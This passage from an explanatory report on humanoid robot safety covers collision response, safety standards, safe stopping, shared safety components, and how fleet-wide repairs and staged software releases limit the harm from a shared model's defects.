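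Fast reactions offer some protection. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, mounted sharp tools on a robot arm. With no collision response, the arm pushed a kitchen knife 35 millimetres into a block of silicone at 0.25 metres a second, today's reduced-speed limit. A blade takes longer to sink into soft material than a hard blow takes to land, so an arm that detects the contact quickly has time to stop or pull back. That could make a stab shallower, though it would not help someone who grasped the blade.

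Factories plan for sharp objects in advance. Roberta Nelson Shea, a specialist in robot safety, told The Fabricator that a gripper can enclose a part so that no edge is exposed. This works if the designer knows which parts are sharp. The revised standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), also assumes that the designer knows what the robot will handle, since the designer must assess the objects and the task program. It contrasts a small, harmful load such as a hot metal bolt with a large, harmless one such as a box of tissues. A general-purpose robot may handle both in one afternoon, and it can rely only on its backbone to distinguish them.

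Like better control, safeguards of this kind reduce the number of accidents but raise the share caused by misidentified objects. Suppose a shared backbone would cause 80 accidents a year from contact with the robot and 20 from misidentifying the objects it handles. If the safeguards prevent 95% of the contact accidents and none of the others, misidentified objects cause 20 of the 24 accidents that remain.

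### Homes and streets

Most of this protection is designed for workplaces. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* excludes consumer products and robots that the public can approach, so the people near the robot are expected to be working adults. It also excludes dangerous loads such as acids, so even in a factory the solvent bottle would need its own assessment. A 2014 standard covers robots in homes and shops. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final approval stage by June 2026.

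Some factory methods are hard to apply in a home. DGUV expects designers to arrange the workspace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head. In a home, a crawling child's head may be anywhere below table height, and a robot that walks from room to room has no fixed workspace to arrange.

A monitored zone is even harder to use in a home. A factory scanner can stop the robot whenever anything enters the zone, because nothing should be there. A home robot that stopped for every chair, dog and curtain would rarely finish a task, so it must distinguish people from furniture. If it uses the shared backbone for this, the backbone's errors also affect the safeguard. A robot that mistook a sleeping person for a pile of blankets would then also fail to slow down near that person.

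China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a top walking speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The limit would make collisions milder in every make of humanoid, but a robot can apply it only when it detects somebody nearby. A separate sensor that detects people without relying on the backbone would make the limit far more dependable.

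*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with software security or standards.

### When stopping causes harm

Cutting the power to a factory arm usually leaves it safely held by its brakes, but a walking humanoid that loses power may fall over. The average humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE. A falling robot of that size could trap a small child or an elderly person.

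A humanoid therefore has to keep moving to stop safely. It may need to take a step, swing an arm or crouch, and any of these movements could hit somebody. Prather and Keller point out that this makes balance part of the safety system. Engineers can estimate a relay's hourly failure rate, but whether a robot regains its balance depends on the floor, the load and how it was moving. If the shared model also controls the whole body, as some newer models do, the safe stop may depend on the model it is meant to protect against. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids this problem.

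Rules for such machines are still in preparation. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft in June 2026, and it covers only workplaces that keep the public out. Novanta, a robot parts supplier helping to draft the standard, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Test methods have developed faster. Prather and Keller found none published specifically for humanoids in 2025, but in September 2026 iXBT.com reported a first international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

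Stopping can be dangerous even when the machine stays upright. A robot that freezes while lifting a patient leaves the patient in the air, and one that stops while pressing on a hand may keep it trapped. DGUV requires a way for the trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that engineers approve in advance a safe way to end each action, then test it at random moments by withdrawing the robot's permission to act.

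These stops can also cause correlated harm. If a faulty update triggers the protective stop on every humanoid in a fleet, hundreds can fall in the same minute. A hundred robotaxis stopped in live traffic, as in Wuhan, can block a city's roads, while a single one is only a nuisance.

### Safeguards that makers share

Safeguards on individual robots are local only if they fail independently. Suppose each safeguard fails to act in one of every 1,000 cases when needed. If the cause is random wear, two robots will both be unprotected in one case in a million. If the cause is instead a design flaw found in one in 1,000 scanner models, and both robots use the same model, they will both be unprotected in one case in 1,000.

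Shared safety parts may become more common. In SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), Markus Bechtel, an engineer at the sensor maker, says he expects smaller companies to rely increasingly on ready-certified components to meet the new rules. A certified scanner is probably better than one a small company would design itself. As with a shared backbone, robots become safer on average, but a larger share of the remaining failures has a common cause.

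Robot makers also share safety settings. ISO adopted DGUV's table of force and pressure limits in 2016 and later moved its rules for robots working beside people into ISO 10218. If the forearm limit were too high for people with fragile skin, any maker's robots could bruise them while complying with it. The limits are cautious, so a serious error of this kind is unlikely. ISO has been preparing a new document on the limits, *Collaborative Safety*, since June 2025.

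Software delivery could also link the safeguards to the model. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, a conference talk by Bogle and Corpuz (2026), describes how Agility Robotics manages its humanoids. One platform delivers software, models, settings and calibrations over the air, and it manages safety systems as well as robots. This doesn't mean that a model update can change a safety limit, but an assessor who wants to treat the safeguards as independent of the model would have to check that one faulty delivery or stolen password could not alter both.

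### One repair for many robots

One advantage of sharing a model is that once engineers find an error, they can correct it in every robot that runs the model, including those that have never encountered it.

Suppose a defect causes an accident once in 10,000 robot-years, and the maker repairs every robot within two weeks of the first accident. A fleet of 100,000 robots would have its first accident after about five weeks on average, and an average of 0.4 more accidents before the repair was complete. Suppose instead that 100 makers have 1,000 robots each, their separate models all contain the same defect, and the makers never learn from one another. About 63 of them would have a first accident within ten years.

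For defects that cause accidents one at a time, quick repair can matter more than variety among models. Separate models are useful because they would not all have the same defect. But even if each had only a 10% chance of containing it, the 100 makers would still have about six first accidents in ten years, while the shared model would average 0.14 accidents in total.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the robot's error. A robot that pours solvent into a drinking glass without spilling may log the task as completed, and a doctor treating the person who drank it may not connect the poisoning with the robot. If the repair came a year after the first accident instead of two weeks, the fleet would have an average of ten more accidents before the repair, instead of 0.4. The calculation also assumes that the repair works, but most of Waymo's reported school-bus violations came after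 the update meant to fix the problem.

Repair does not help the people harmed before it happens, and it cannot limit a simultaneous failure that is over before anyone can respond. Agility's engineers rank fast recovery above preventing failures. That ranking makes sense for a robot that loses its network connection and stops working, but not for failures that could poison people.

### What a staged release can catch

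An update meant to repair every robot could instead break them all, so a maker can limit the risk by releasing it in stages. It might install the update on 1% of the fleet, watch for trouble, then continue to 10% and finally to the rest. If the first robots do badly, engineers restore the old version on them, and the other 99% never receive the faulty update.

How well this works depends on how common the fault is. If it causes a failure with probability r on each robot-day, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N robot-days is

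P(seen) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Suppose 1,000 robots from a fleet of 100,000 try the update for a week, which gives 7,000 robot-days.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance of seeing it in the trial | Failures a day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 robot-days | 99.9% | 100 |
| Once in 10,000 robot-days | 50% | 10 |
| Once in 100,000 robot-days | 7% | 1 |
| Once in a million robot-days | 0.7% | 0.1 |

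A staged release protects well against an update that would cripple the fleet, but poorly against one that adds a rare semantic error. The maker would need about 300,000 robot-days, or 10,000 robots running for a month, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 robot-days. Engineers would still have to recognise the failure as new.

A trial can also miss a fault if its robots don't encounter the conditions that expose it. A trial during the summer holidays would reveal little about how robots respond to school buses, and a trial in warehouses would reveal little about how they work in kitchens. Some faults, such as one that makes every robot contact the same server at midnight, appear only when most of the fleet has the update. Makers can reduce these gaps by running trials at many kinds of site and by replaying old recordings through the new model before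 any robot receives it.

Delaying an update prolongs harm when the update repairs an existing defect. If the defect causes ten accidents a year, a month of trials means less than one extra accident on average, which is worth accepting to avoid a bad update. If it causes ten a day, the same month means about 300 more, and the maker would do better to restrict the robots at once and release the repair quickly.

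### Makers that repair at different speeds

The supplier of a backbone usually can't update other companies' robots. Each maker has to obtain the corrected backbone, repeat its own fine-tuning, check that the robot still does its job, and persuade its customers to install the update. Fine-tuning on the old recordings might bring the error back.

Safety checks can add further delay. DGUV lists program changes among the things that can alter contact forces and require new measurements. SICK notes that a significant change to an existing system in the EU requires a new conformity assessment. Small manufacturers may have few people to do this work, and those that have gone out of business won't do it.

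The slowest makers can account for most of the harm that occurs after a correction is published. Suppose five makers have 20,000 robots each, and the shared defect causes two accidents a year in each fleet. Once the supplier publishes a correction, four makers take two weeks, one month, two months and six months to install it, and the fifth never does. Over the next two years, the five fleets would have about 5.6 accidents in total, four of them in the fifth maker's fleet. If all five makers had installed the correction in two weeks, the total would have been about 0.4.

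The same delays offer some protection if the supplier's correction contains a new fault. The fault would appear first in the robots of the maker that installed the correction soonest, as in a staged release, and other makers could wait. But those makers would benefit only if they heard about the failure and knew that their robots used the same backbone. China may build part of the system needed for this. It has proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, and the draft plan calls for a unique identifier for each robot, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). If regulators linked each identifier to the robot's current backbone and software version, they could use a defect found in one maker's robot to identify all the others that might have it.
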